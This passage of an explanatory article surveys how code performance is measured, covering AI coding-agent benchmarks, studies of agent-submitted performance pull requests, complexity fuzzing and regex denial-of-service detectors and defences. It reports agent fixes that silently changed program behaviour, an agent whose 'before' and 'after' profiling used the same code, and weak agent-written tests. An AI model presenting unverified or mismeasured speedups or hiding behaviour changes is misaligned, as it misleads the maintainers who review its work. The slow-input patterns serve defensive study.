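The averages can also be misleading. GLM-5.1 has the highest geometric mean speedup, 9.9, but did not come first on any task. Its average leaves out two tasks on which it has no valid result. This raises the average, because the best speedups by any agent on those tasks were only 1.3 and 2.3. GPT-5.5 in the same framework, OpenCode, has a mean of 9.2 over 11 tasks. On the nine tasks that both completed, GPT-5.5's mean is 13.7 and GLM-5.1's is 9.8.

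Each score in the main results also comes from a single run. Cui and colleagues reran some combinations in a small follow-up experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had made one data-processing program 23.2 times as fast in the main evaluation, but its first sessions in the follow-up achieved speedups of only 1.65 and 2.39 times. Unless the conditions differed in a way the paper doesn't mention, luck had a large effect. Replacing 23.2 with 1.65 would lower this combination's mean over all 12 tasks from 6.7 to about 5.4.

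### Java patches that helped and harmed

In *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) collected 65 changes that developers had made to speed up four Java projects. They gave the original code to four language models, sometimes with a description of the problem, the developers' own benchmark, or both. The models could repair patches that didn't compile or failed the tests. The researchers then timed every working patch on the developers' benchmark and divided its speed by the original code's speed, so a ratio below 1 is a slowdown.

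The patches with ratios of 0.34 and 8.81 come from different models working on different tasks. DeepSeek R1 wrote the first, for the networking library Netty. The developers had achieved a ratio of 1.21 by changing the order in which a queue hands out items, so that recently used data is more likely to be in the processor's cache. DeepSeek wrongly diagnosed a problem with coordination between threads and rewrote a frequently used function, making it longer. Yi and colleagues think the added length probably prevented the Java runtime from optimizing the function. With other prompts, DeepSeek's patches for this task had ratios between 0.38 and 0.80, so all of them made the code slower.

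Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the ratio of 8.81 on the data-streaming system Kafka. The developers had split a lock, which makes threads wait for one another, into several locks and gained 28%. Gemini found a way to avoid taking the lock in some cases, but only when the prompt included the benchmark and no description of the problem. With the other three prompts, its ratios were between 1.14 and 1.26.

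The project averages hide differences of this kind. On 19 tasks from the database system Presto, Gemini's geometric mean speedup was 4.99 when it had both the benchmark and the description. The median is 1.04 if a missing patch counts as 1, the value that reproduces the published average. Much of the difference comes from a single task, where Gemini made the code about 118,000 times as fast. Without that task, the mean would be about 2.9. The developers' fix for it was even faster.

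Developers often have several benchmarks for one piece of code, or run one benchmark with different settings. For each task, Yi and colleagues used the benchmark and settings on which the developers' fix had produced the largest gain. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model made the same improvement, but it would miss any slowdown the model's patch caused in uses of the code that the chosen benchmark doesn't cover.

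The models are from 2025 and could not profile or time the code while working on it. An agent that can run the benchmark has a good chance of noticing that its version is three times slower and discarding it.

### A loop optimizer that measures its changes

*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) found that measuring each attempt prevents many slowdowns. In its system, ComPilot, a language model proposes changes to a program's loops, such as running iterations in parallel or processing the data in blocks. A compiler checks that the change cannot alter the result, applies it and times the new version. The model uses the measured speedup or slowdown to choose its next proposal, and at the end ComPilot keeps the fastest version.

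Merouani and colleagues tested ComPilot on 30 small numerical programs, each with five sizes of input, which makes 150 cases. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and inexpensive model, ran each case 40 times and took the median. Over all cases, the geometric mean of the speedups was 2.66, but the distribution is very uneven:

- half of the cases had a speedup of at least 1.24
- a quarter had a speedup of at least 3.6
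- the top tenth were above 23.65
- the highest speedup was 339, for a program that calculates correlations on the largest input.

The best case benefited from running in parallel on a machine with 48 threads. Three of the programs gained almost nothing at any size because their loop iterations depend on one another in complicated ways. Someone who expected a speedup of 2.66 would get less than that more than half the time.

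The choice of inputs matters even more in the comparison with Pluto, an established optimizer that follows fixed rules and doesn't time the programs it produces. In the best of five runs, ComPilot's programs were on average 2.94 times as fast as Pluto's. They were 16.35 times as fast on the smallest inputs, about as fast on large ones and 18% slower on the largest. A user with large data sets would therefore choose Pluto, although ComPilot has the better average.

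Part of ComPilot's lead comes from slowdowns that Pluto caused. On one program, ComPilot's code ran no faster than the original but about six times as fast as Pluto's, because Pluto had slowed the program down. If a user kept the original code whenever Pluto's version was slower, ComPilot's average speedup over Pluto would fall from 2.94 to 1.78.

ComPilot optimizes each input size separately, so each speedup is for a program tuned to the size on which it was timed. The same program may get a different speedup on data of another size.

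### Performance fixes submitted to real projects

Outside benchmarks, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. In September 2026, Qi and colleagues published a study of performance fixes that agents had submitted as pull requests. They started with 71,677 pull requests by six agents, including GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, up to October 2025. A text filter reduced these to 7,660 candidates, and language models narrowed them to 1,613. Three of the researchers checked those by hand and confirmed 1,262 performance fixes in 582 projects.

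Maintainers had reached a decision on 1,105 of the fixes and merged 57% of them. They gave no reason for 61% of the rejections and asked for a measurement in only 3%. Qi and colleagues therefore ran some of the fixes themselves, using different methods for rejected and merged ones.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Random sample of fixes that reported a measurement | Hand-picked fixes that changed a test and were practical to run |
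| Fixes that ran | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Timing | 3 runs of each version on one workload | 12 runs of each version at three workload sizes |
| Main criterion for success | At least half the claimed gain | At least 5% faster, and consistent with any figure claimed |
| Met the criterion | 6 | 18 |
| Faster, but by too little | 4 | 3 |
| Did not deliver | 13 | 9 |

The two columns can't show whether maintainers are good at recognizing fixes that work, because the selection, timing and criteria differ between them. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, a Claude agent had to construct the workload, so some claims may have failed because the original developer had a different use in mind. The merged sample over-represents small, self-contained fixes, whose gains disappear most easily, so it may overstate the share that don't work as claimed.

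Some individual results are serious whatever the true rate is. One rejected fix to a query engine moved the row limit to a different point in the query, and a query on 1,000 rows ran 80 times slower. A cache in an add-on for the 3D program Blender made a benchmark 57 times slower. The agent had profiled the same version of the code for both its "before" and "after" measurements.

Whether a fix appears to speed up code can depend on the input size used to test it. When tested at three sizes, eight of the 30 merged fixes were slower than the old code at one of the sizes, and five of the 18 successful fixes helped only at the larger sizes. One fix to a Java library replaced a scan through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list still to be searched. The new code was 9% slower with the four keys in the agent's own test, but 4.8 times faster with 600 keys.

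The same fix could also fail to find a key if the program had added its keys in descending order. The project later corrected this fault. The fix was one of 14 merged fixes that changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. Qi and colleagues found these changes by generating new tests for every altered line and running them on both versions.

The agents' own tests gave little protection. Only 11% of all fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Among the merged fixes that the researchers ran, 28 had tests that could run on the old code. For 17 of those, the unchanged tests passed on the old code, so they could not have detected the loss of the improvement. In one rejected fix, a new test required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code needed about 41 microseconds, so the function could have become more than 2,000 times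 slower and still passed.

A better test accompanied a fix to a scheduling program. The agent reported that the fix cut a slow calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The test used up to 2,000 date ranges and set a limit of two seconds, which a reviewer proposed lowering to one. Either limit would catch a return to the old method, but even the one-second limit would let the new code become 14 times slower without failing the test.

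### What agents report about their testing

Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, examined how people and agents who submit performance changes support their claims. An earlier pilot by the same group found that agents reported some validation in 45.7% of their pull requests, and humans in 63.6%. That gap is now out of date, because the pilot ended in August 2025. The pilot also compared 324 agent pull requests with only 83 human ones, which came from more popular projects.

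The larger study, published in October 2026, covers 1,130 pull requests by agents and 1,130 by humans between December 2024 and June 2026. The researchers applied the same popularity threshold to both groups and matched the number of pull requests week by week. Agents reported validation in 82.3% of pull requests and humans in 80.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Agents reported it less often than humans during the first half of the period, consistent with the pilot, but the rate then rose above 90% in both groups.

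Among changes with some validation, agents relied on benchmarks less often than humans did (46.1% compared with 57.2%) and on reasoning about the code more often (51.4% compared with 39.3%). By the end of the period, however, agents' use of benchmarks had caught up with humans'.

No benchmark can rule out a slow input, so reasoning about the code is sometimes at least as strong as benchmark evidence. But reasoning doesn't show that the new version is faster in practice. The DeepSeek patch for Netty, for example, was based on plausible reasoning but made the code slower. A reviewer who cares about both typical and worst-case performance would want to see both benchmarks and reasoning.

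These figures also don't measure whether the claims were true. Three language models classified the text of each pull request by majority vote, and Peng and colleagues did not run any of the code. Informal statements that someone had tried the change counted as validation. Only about half of the changes with validation, by agents or humans, reported any performance figure.

### The case for averages, and its limit

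Using the same inputs for every agent makes average scores easier to compare, because a difference is more likely to reflect the agents than the choice of tasks. Later models can be tested on the same inputs too. Averaging also evens out some of the luck in individual runs. ComPilot's results varied widely from run to run on some programs, but the 95% confidence interval for its overall mean was only 2.60 to 2.77.

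Fixed inputs are also cheap to reuse. Jing and colleagues put the cost of generating one model's answers to all 1,854 tasks in PerfCodeBench at under $50, and they can store the baseline and expert timings to reuse with the next model. A shortcut audit like the one for PERFOPT-Bench needs an expert to review each suspicious result. An average is a sensible place to start for someone choosing between two agents or checking whether a new version has become worse at ordinary tasks.

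Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs can't limit how badly it performs on others. If a program recognized the benchmark's inputs and handled them normally, but waited for an hour on any other input, the delay would hardly affect its score. Few programs would be designed to do this, but FRE and FrankenSQLite came close to it by accident.

Adding more test inputs helps less when the slow ones are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 makes a program hang. A test suite of 1,000 requests drawn at random from real use would miss the problem about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90), but on a website with a million requests a day, the program would hang about 100 times a day.

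Choosing test inputs carefully can work better than sampling them at random. The merged fixes show why it helps to test several input sizes, including some much larger than those in the agent's own tests. The regex examples suggest including inputs that almost match, and FrankenSQLite suggests naming columns as real users would. A person choosing inputs still has to guess which ones might be slow, but automated searches can find slow inputs that nobody would have thought to try.

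## Searching for the inputs that make code slow

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Developers mostly use it to find inputs that crash a program, but it can also search for inputs that make the program slow. This variant, called complexity fuzzing, favours inputs that make the program do the most work.

### How ordinary fuzzing works

A typical fuzzer uses coverage, a record of which parts of the code have run, to guide its search:

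1. It starts with one or more sample inputs, called seeds.
2. It picks a saved input and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a block or pasting in part of another input.
3. It runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran.
4. It saves the new input if that input reached code no earlier input had reached, and otherwise discards it.
5. It goes back to step 2 until the time runs out.

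Most mutations don't help the search, but each run is very short, so the search can try many of them. *PerfFuzz* (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) ran a small word-counting program on more than 6,000 inputs a second, or over 20 million an hour.

Coverage is a poor guide to slowness, because a loop that runs a million times covers the same lines as one that runs twice. To find slow inputs, the fuzzer needs a different rule for what to save in step 4.

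### SlowFuzz and the sorted list

*SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) changes the rule so that the fuzzer saves an input if the program executes more instructions on it than on earlier inputs. It counts instructions because running times also depend on what else the computer is doing. When the search was guided by time, the slowest input it found for one sorting program was no more than 23% slower than the fastest. Guided by instruction counts, the search found an input that took 3.3 times as many instructions.

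They explain the method with quicksort, a common way of sorting a list. Quicksort picks one element as the pivot, divides the others into those smaller and those larger than the pivot, and sorts each group the same way. It is fast when the two groups are about equal in size. A simple version always uses the first element as the pivot. This version is slow on a list that is already sorted, because the first element is the smallest, so one group is empty and the other contains all the remaining elements.

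| List | Elements examined in each pass | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 | 5 + 3 | 8 |
| 1, 5, 3, 7, 9 | 5 + 4 + 2 | 11 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 14 |

Suppose SlowFuzz starts with the first list. Changing the 8 to a 1 makes quicksort do more work, so SlowFuzz saves the second list. Changing the 3 to a 6 then gives a sorted list, the worst case. SlowFuzz needs no information about sorting or pivots to find it. Random testing would be unlikely to find a sorted list when the lists are longer, since a random arrangement of 20 different numbers has only about a 1 in 2.4 × 10^18 chance of being in order.

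Petsios and colleagues ran SlowFuzz 100 times on this kind of quicksort, with inputs of 64 bytes and a million mutations per run. On average it reached about 84% of the theoretical worst case. The slowest input took 5.12 times as many instructions as the fastest one, and the gap would be larger with longer inputs. To sort 64 numbers, this quicksort examines 2,079 elements if they are already in order and about 400 if they are in random order. For 1,000 numbers, the totals are 500,499 and roughly 12,000.

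The sorting functions in real systems choose their pivots more carefully. SlowFuzz still found inputs that took more than three times as many instructions as the fastest ones in Apple's and OpenBSD's versions, but only 26% more in GNU's and 9% more in NetBSD's. Ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing did much worse. The SlowFuzz paper reports a best slowdown of under 5% for it across all four, although a later experiment in the paper shows 23% for OpenBSD's.

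SlowFuzz also generated slow regexes from a list of regex symbols, with a limit of ten characters and no rules for combining them. In 100 sessions it produced 6,201 valid patterns that slowed down matching. A separate analysis program classified 78 of these as exponential, including `(b+)+c`, which has the same nested repetition as `(a+)+$`.

### Why PerfFuzz keeps inputs that do less work

A search that only accepts increases in total work can get stuck. Lemieux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that counts the words in a text. The program stores the words in a hash table and becomes slow if many different words land in the same bucket.

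The seed is "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", whose eight different words go into separate buckets. One mutation replaces the space between "brown" and "fox" with an underscore. The new word, "brown_fox", lands in the same bucket as "dog". This is the first step towards a text full of collisions, which would take quadratic time. But the text now has one word fewer, so the program does less work in total, and a fuzzer that follows SlowFuzz's rule discards the mutated text.

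PerfFuzz keeps a separate record for each edge, a possible step from one block of code to the next. It saves an input if that input uses any edge more often than every earlier input did:

count(new input, e) > highest count for e so far, for at least one edge e

The mutated sentence passes this test because it is the first input to run the code that handles collisions. In 19 of 20 runs with inputs of up to 60 bytes, PerfFuzz went on to find text that was very effective at slowing the program. The text begins with several words that collide, then repeats the one that takes longest to find in the bucket.

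Lemieux and colleagues also compared the two fuzzers on four widely used C libraries that read image, XML and compressed files. Each fuzzer ran 20 times for six hours, with inputs of up to 500 bytes. PerfFuzz's slowest inputs made the libraries take 1.9 to 24.7 times as many steps as SlowFuzz's did, even though SlowFuzz tries to maximize the total number of steps and tested more inputs. PerfFuzz's separate records may not explain the whole difference, since the two fuzzers also choose and mutate their inputs differently.

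### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

A slow input proves that a problem exists. Anyone can confirm it by running the program on that input again, regardless of how the fuzzer found it. Its running time is also a lower bound on the worst case for inputs of that size. A reviewer can run the version from before the agent's change on the same input to find out whether the agent introduced the problem.

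A search that finds no slow inputs does not establish an upper bound on running time. Lemieux and colleagues gave PerfFuzz and SlowFuzz an hour per run to find slow inputs for a regex that checks web addresses. PerfFuzz found inputs whose matching time grew quadratically. The slowest inputs from SlowFuzz grew only a little faster than linearly, so someone who had used SlowFuzz alone could have concluded that the regex was nearly safe.

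Stopping a search too early can be just as misleading. In another experiment by Petsios and colleagues, SlowFuzz looked for small compressed files that the program bzip2 would be slow to unpack. After an hour, its files still took about 0.0006 seconds each. Six minutes later it had found one that took 0.1 seconds, and it eventually reached about 0.2 seconds, some 300 times as long as at the start. With a one-hour limit, the search would have found no problem. So the 9% result for NetBSD's sorting function may mean that the function is safe or that the search got stuck.

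The limit on input size also affects what a search can find. Stack Overflow's regex caused an outage on a run of about 20,000 whitespace characters. A run of 500, the longest that would fit in the inputs for the four C libraries, needs about 125,000 checks and takes less than a millisecond. A fuzzer that counts steps can still reveal quadratic growth at such sizes, but only if someone compares the results for several input lengths, as Lemieux and colleagues did with lengths from 10 to 60 bytes. A report of an unsuccessful search therefore needs to include the size limit, the running time, and what the fuzzer was trying to maximize.

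### Using a language model to guide the search

SlowFuzz and PerfFuzz treat an input as a string of bytes. If a program requires a particular format, most random changes produce an input it rejects immediately. Newer methods use language models to keep inputs valid and to work out what might make the program slow.

Making inputs as large as possible is often not enough to make code slow. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that looks for whole numbers x and y, zero or greater, such that ax + by = c. It tries up to 10,000 values for each. With the largest numbers the problem allows, a = 100, b = 100 and c = 10,000, the program finishes quickly because x = 0 and y = 100 is a solution. If c is 9,999 instead, there is no solution, and the program may try nearly all 100 million pairs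 before it stops.

Their system, WEDGE, finds conditions of this kind in four steps:

1. It runs the program on existing tests and picks two inputs that look alike but need very different numbers of instructions.
2. A language model compares how often each line ran on the two inputs. It then writes conditions that should make the program slow, such as a list being in reverse order.
3. The model inserts these conditions into a copy of the program as extra `if` statements.
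4. A coverage-guided fuzzer, AFL++, searches for inputs for an hour.

In the third step, an ordinary fuzzer searches for inputs that make the code slow. An input that meets one of the conditions runs the code inside the new `if` statement, so the fuzzer counts it as reaching new code and saves it. The language model also writes the program that mutates the inputs, so that most of them stay valid. Removing these custom mutations reduced the average number of instructions by about three quarters, whereas removing the `if` statements reduced it by a third.

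Yang and colleagues tested WEDGE on 33,020 C++ solutions to 154 programming-competition problems from the CodeContests collection. They compared it with asking a language model directly for a program that generates slow tests. They also compared it with EvalPerf, a 2024 method in which a language model writes an input generator and the system increases the input size until the program runs out of time or memory.

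| Source of the tests | Mean instructions (millions) | Median instructions (millions) | Mean slowdown over the original tests | Median slowdown over the original tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WEDGE | 596 | 75 | 363 | 1.65 |
| Direct request to a language model | 387 | 60 | 275 | 1.52 |
| EvalPerf, using the slowest solution | 323 | 44 | 146 | 1.63 |
| AFL++ alone | 149 | 1 | 30 | 0.99 |

On average, WEDGE's tests made programs execute 84.5% more processor instructions than EvalPerf's tests did (596 million compared with 323 million). This is WEDGE's headline figure, and it comes from the first column. At the median, the increase was 70.5%. Running time may not have increased by the same percentage.

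Compared with the tests that came with the problems, WEDGE's tests slowed programs down by a factor of 363 on average but only 1.65 at the median. A small share of programs with enormous slowdowns must account for most of that average. Those programs are the valuable result for someone looking for rare failures, but a typical program slows down far less than the average. WEDGE also takes a lot of computation, since every program needs its own language-model queries and an hour of fuzzing.

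*Pathogen* (Ishimwe and Nguyen, 2025) presents PathoGen, an evolutionary search like SlowFuzz in which a language model proposes the candidate inputs, so the search doesn't depend on random changes to bytes or a handwritten description of the input format. PathoGen tracks progress at each input size and spends more time on the sizes most likely to reveal the worst case. Ishimwe and Nguyen report that it was more efficient than other general-purpose fuzzers and produced more valid inputs. It did about as well as specialized fuzzers on the kinds of input they were built for.

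PathoGen also reached the worst-case growth that theory predicts for textbook algorithms. The slowdowns it caused in real applications are stronger evidence, because a language model's training data probably describes the textbook worst cases.

Coding agents may take over part of this work. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye (2026) study ordinary fuzzing. They have agents write an input generator for each program and investigate whether a good enough generator makes coverage guidance and mutation unnecessary.

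### Slow inputs from the problem statement alone

All these fuzzers need a program to run. *STAB* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the problem description to generate inputs that make code slow, before using any solution.

The first part of their system works out the largest input the problem allows. This can take some calculation because the limits may depend on one another. For example, if a grid can have up to 100,000 rows but no more than 1,000,000 cells, the system can't choose the numbers of rows and columns separately.

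The second part matches the problem to a catalog of 13 families of algorithms with known worst cases. For sorting, the suggested input is a list that is already sorted or in reverse order. For hash tables, it is items that all land in one bucket, and for trees, a single long branch. A language model then writes a short program that generates test inputs with the sizes and the suggested structure.

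Lim and colleagues tested STAB on 270 CodeContests problems, with five accepted solutions in each of three programming languages. A generated test counted as a success if a solution took longer on it than on any of the problem's original tests. They compared STAB with simply asking the same language model for a test generator.

| Language model | Successful tests, plain request | Successful tests, STAB |
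|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 66.1% | 70.8% |

The average rose from 50.43% to 73.45% for the two open models (Qwen and Gemma) and from 57.45% to 71.85% for the two closed ones. GPT-5.4 nano gained least because it already did well with a plain request. Giving it the catalog without the size calculation worked slightly worse than giving it neither. All four models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might need even less help.

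On the same measure, WEDGE and EvalPerf each averaged about 36.5%, although both could use an existing solution. WEDGE scored higher with Gemini (39% to 28%), while EvalPerf scored higher with GPT-5.4 nano (45% to 34%). The measure counts a test that is 1% slower than the slowest original test the same as one that is 1,000 times slower. STAB's lead therefore means that its tests set a new maximum running time more often, but they don't necessarily cause larger slowdowns than WEDGE's.

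STAB's approach has an advantage for judging agents, because a reviewer can generate the tests before the agent writes any code and keep them as a holdout. Large inputs alone would probably have exposed FrankenSQLite's scan, but an input that slows down the regex `(a+)+$` also needs the right structure. A long string of b's does not slow it down.

The method is less suitable for most ordinary software, which rarely comes with a precise statement of the largest allowed input. Lim and colleagues also warn that the catalog doesn't cover slowness that arises only when several algorithms interact.

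### Generated tests can reveal hidden improvements

Weak tests can also hide a real improvement. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks of small Python functions, including EvalPerf. Each task comes with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, and the supposedly faster solution was faster by a statistically significant margin in only 94 tasks (6.11%).

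They then compared the two solutions by hand for 308 of the other tasks. In 15 the solutions were identical, and in 84 they differed only in ways that should not affect speed, such as renamed variables. The remaining 209 contained changes that could make the code faster, but the tests were usually too small to show it.

In one task, the function checks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every set of three, while the faster one takes about one step for each pair. The longest list in the tests had six numbers, which makes 20 sets of three and 15 pairs. If a list had 1,000 numbers and no three added up to zero, the standard solution would try about 166 million sets, while the faster one would take about 500,000 steps.

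To find better tests, Le and colleagues built a system of three language-model agents that write tests, diagnose the ones that fail and repair them. They used it on 1,345 tasks where the original tests had shown no significant difference, after excluding 99 in which they had found no meaningful change. The faster solution was significantly faster in 323 tasks (24.01%) when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the tests and in 342 (25.43%) when GPT-4o did. With COFFE, an earlier test generator, the counts for the same two models were 27 and 6.

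The new tests also showed much larger differences between three language models, all now old, than the original tests had. On the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote significantly faster code than the standard solution in 10% of the 1,538 tasks, GPT-4o mini in 6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5%. On the new tests, which GPT-4o wrote, the figures were 45%, 26% and 17%.

Many of these gains came simply from larger inputs. For one function that handles text, the longest original test had ten characters, while the new tests had a million. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may still miss the worst case. The repair agent is instructed to fix inputs that are likely to time out, which could remove some of the slowest ones.

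The statistical test also checked only for improvements. If a "faster" solution became much slower on the new inputs or timed out, the study grouped its task with those that showed no significant improvement. A reviewer worried about slowdowns would need to test for them separately.

WEDGE's tests had a similar effect on code that a language model had already tried to speed up. For one model, the average speedup rose from 1.21 on the original tests to 3.01 on WEDGE's when measured in instructions, but only from 1.32 to 1.38 when measured in time.

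### Regex detectors and how much they disagree

A regex is small enough for a program to analyze directly. Some detectors are static, meaning they examine the pattern without running it, and they look for text that could match in more than one way. They can in principle consider every possible string, but they may flag patterns that are harmless in practice. For example, a detector that only looked for nested repetition would flag `(a+)+`. Without the `$`, this pattern matches as soon as the engine finds an `a`, so the engine doesn't try other ways of splitting the letters.

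A dynamic detector runs the regex on many strings, searching for one that makes it slow. Finding one proves that the regex can be slow, but as with any fuzzer, an unsuccessful search doesn't rule it out. A hybrid detector uses static analysis to find suspicious parts of the regex, then builds strings from them and runs the regex on those strings to check whether it is slow.

Mahassadi and colleagues compared five detectors. They used 2,853 regexes from RegexLib, a public collection, and about 650 from software before and after fixes for ReDoS flaws. The results for RegexLib were:

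| Detector | Type | Regexes flagged |
|---|---|---:|
| SafeRegex | Static | 608 |
| RAT | Static | 74 |
| Rescue | Dynamic | 211, plus 680 timeouts |
| ReDoSHunter | Hybrid | At most 517 |
| Revealer | Hybrid | 198 |

The paper lists ReDoSHunter's results by type of flaw, and a regex can have more than one, so 517 is an upper limit.

At least one of the five detectors flagged 1,411 of the regexes. Of these, 1,051 (74%) were flagged by only one detector, and 5 were flagged by all five. Those 5 regexes were simple patterns with overlapping repetitions.

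The detectors disagree partly because their definitions differ. ReDoSHunter looks for some kinds of polynomial growth that the other detectors ignore, so the researchers expected it to flag regexes that the others did not. They suspect that many of SafeRegex's warnings are false alarms. RAT's developer designed it to avoid false alarms. It flagged the fewest regexes, but these included a few that no other detector flagged.

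The detectors also miss some known flaws. One regex behind a vulnerability reported in 2018 contains a typical overlap between two repetitions. ReDoSHunter, Revealer and Rescue flagged it, but SafeRegex and RAT did not. Another reported flaw involved a backreference. RAT, which doesn't support backreferences, missed it, and so did Revealer, which does support them.

For most of the regexes, nobody has established whether they are vulnerable, so these counts can't show which detector is most accurate. Mahassadi and colleagues suggest combining the results, for example by treating a regex as vulnerable if both hybrid detectors flag it. That should remove some false alarms, but they chose their rules after looking at the same data, so the rules still need testing on other regexes.

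They also tried RegexScalpel, which rewrites vulnerable regexes automatically. Under the combined rules, 537 regexes were vulnerable. RegexScalpel proposed new versions for 401 of them, and 364 of those passed when the researchers reran the detectors. A repaired regex may not match the same strings as the original. It can also still be vulnerable. One common repair limits a repetition to 500, but `(a+)+$` can become very slow on only about thirty letters.

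When detectors give conflicting results for a regex in an agent's code, a reviewer can often settle the question by taking a slow string that a dynamic or hybrid detector found and timing the match in the engine the program will use. If the match is slow, the warning was right. If no detector finds a slow string, the regex may be safe, or the search may have missed one.

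## Bounding the worst case by design

A search for slow inputs can find nothing even when one exists. To rule one out, a developer has to choose a method with a proven limit on its running time, or stop the work before it takes too long. Regex users have four main options: a linear-time engine, a backtracking engine that records failed attempts, a limit on steps or time, and a limit on input length. These options differ a lot in their guarantees and drawbacks.

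### Linear-time engines

RE2, Go's standard regex package and Rust's regex crate all use versions of Thompson's method, which follows every possible match at once. The Rust crate's documentation, *Crate regex* on docs.rs, guarantees that one search takes at most O(m × n) time, where m is proportional to the size of the regex and n to the length of the text. This bound holds for every regex the crate accepts and for every text, so developers don't have to find the slowest input to limit the worst case.

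The main drawback is that the crate supports neither backreferences nor look-around, which checks the text before or after a match without including it. Thompson's method can't handle backreferences because it doesn't record the route to each state. Uezato (2026) notes in *Product-Linear POSIX Parsing* that matching is NP-complete if a pattern can refer back to any number of groups, so a fast method for all such patterns is very unlikely to exist. For a more restricted case, Kumabe and Uezato found a method that takes O(n log² n) time for any fixed regex that uses at most one backreference in any attempt.

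The factor m can also cause trouble, because a short regex can expand into a very large one. The pattern `a{5}` means exactly five a's, and the engine expands the 19-character pattern `a{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}` into 15,625 of them. Rust's regex crate therefore won't compile a regex above a size limit, which the developer can adjust. According to docs.rs, a regex that is too big will probably be slow whatever the text contains. An ordinary benchmark will show this problem, so it is much easier to catch than catastrophic backtracking.

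Linear-time engines can be fast on average. The Rust crate that beat FRE in Luu's audit is a linear-time engine. But Google's *RE2/J* (2015), which announced a Java version of RE2, said the library was not always faster than Java's standard engine, and V8's developers found their own linear-time engine far slower on common patterns.

*RE#* (2026), a blog post about a newer engine, explains a technique that gives the Rust crate part of its speed. The first time an engine reaches a given set of states and reads a given character, it computes the next set and stores it in a table. After that, it looks up the next set in the table. A regex with m states could need as many as 2^m sets, so RE2 and the Rust crate add a set only when the text leads to it.

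### Remembering failed attempts

With memoization, a backtracking engine records each pair of pattern and text positions from which it has already failed, so it can avoid most of its repeated work.

In the earlier example of matching `(a+)+$` against the string aaab, the engine first puts all three a's in one group and fails at the b. It records that being inside a group after the third letter cannot lead to a match. Next it shortens the first group to aa and puts the last a in a second group. This leads to the same place in the pattern and the text, so the engine finds the record and abandons this split immediately. For thirty a's, it needs only a few records per letter instead of trying half a billion splits.

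There are at most about m × n combinations, so for ordinary regexes this also makes the time linear in the length of the text. However, recording the combinations takes memory. A regex with 100 states and a text of a million characters can produce 100 million combinations, which take up 12.5 megabytes at one bit each. Bhuiyan and colleagues report that Ruby's developers chose to record every combination, although a more selective version would have needed less memory.

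Memoization is harder with backreferences, because a match attempt that failed with one captured text might succeed with another. Ruby turns memoization off for regexes that use features like backreferences, and offers a time limit instead.

### Limits on time, steps and length

A time limit works with any regex, including one with backreferences. Microsoft's .NET has offered one since 2012. PHP instead limits the number of times the engine backtracks. This kind of limit has the advantage of stopping a match at the same point on every machine, whereas a match may exceed a time limit only when the computer is busy.

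Either kind of limit replaces a hang with an error, but doesn't make the match faster. It can even produce a wrong answer, as when PCRE reported "no match" for a matching string in Cox's test. The program therefore needs a way to handle matches that reach the limit. A web firewall, for example, must either block a request that may be harmless or let through one that may be an attack.

The right time limit is also hard to choose. A low limit stops legitimate work on large inputs, while a high one allows many searches to overload the system together even though each stays below it. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that an attacker with modest resources could harm a server with delays of less than a second. At Stack Overflow, matching probably took about a second per page load, so a five-second limit would never have taken effect.

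Limiting the length of the input is simple, and the web servers nginx and Apache Tomcat already limit request headers to about 8,000 characters. At that length, a quadratic regex takes roughly a tenth of a second, but a cubic one could run for several minutes. An exponential regex would not finish in any practical amount of time, so a length limit works best together with a linear-time engine.

### Which engines have adopted these defences

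Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the standard regex engines of nine programming languages:

| Language | Defence | Introduced | On by default | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript (V8 in Node.js) | Additional linear-time engine | 2020 | No | Partly safe |
| Ruby | Memoization, time limit | 2022 | Yes (memoization) | Partly safe |
| C# (.NET) | Time limit, additional linear-time engine | 2012, 2022 | No | Partly safe |
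| Java (OpenJDK) | Limited memoization | 2016 | Yes | Partly safe |
| PHP | Step limit | | Yes | Partly safe |
| Perl | Some memoization, step limit | | Yes | Partly safe |
| Rust | Linear-time engine | | Yes | Safe |
| Go | Linear-time engine | | Yes | Safe |
| Python | None | | | Not safe |

They also tested the newer defences on 500 regexes that a detector had classed as exponential and 500 it had classed as polynomial. They generated slow inputs for these regexes and compared each engine's latest version with the one from before the change. Far fewer regexes were slow in the new versions. Exponential cases disappeared in C# and JavaScript, but some remained in Ruby and Java. Polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java. They had switched on the optional defences for this test, so a C# or JavaScript program with default settings would have less protection than these results suggest.

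Adding a defence took a moderate amount of code. Ruby's changes came to 1,100 lines, about 5% of the size of its existing engine. .NET's new engine took 5,417 lines, or 35% of the size of its existing one.

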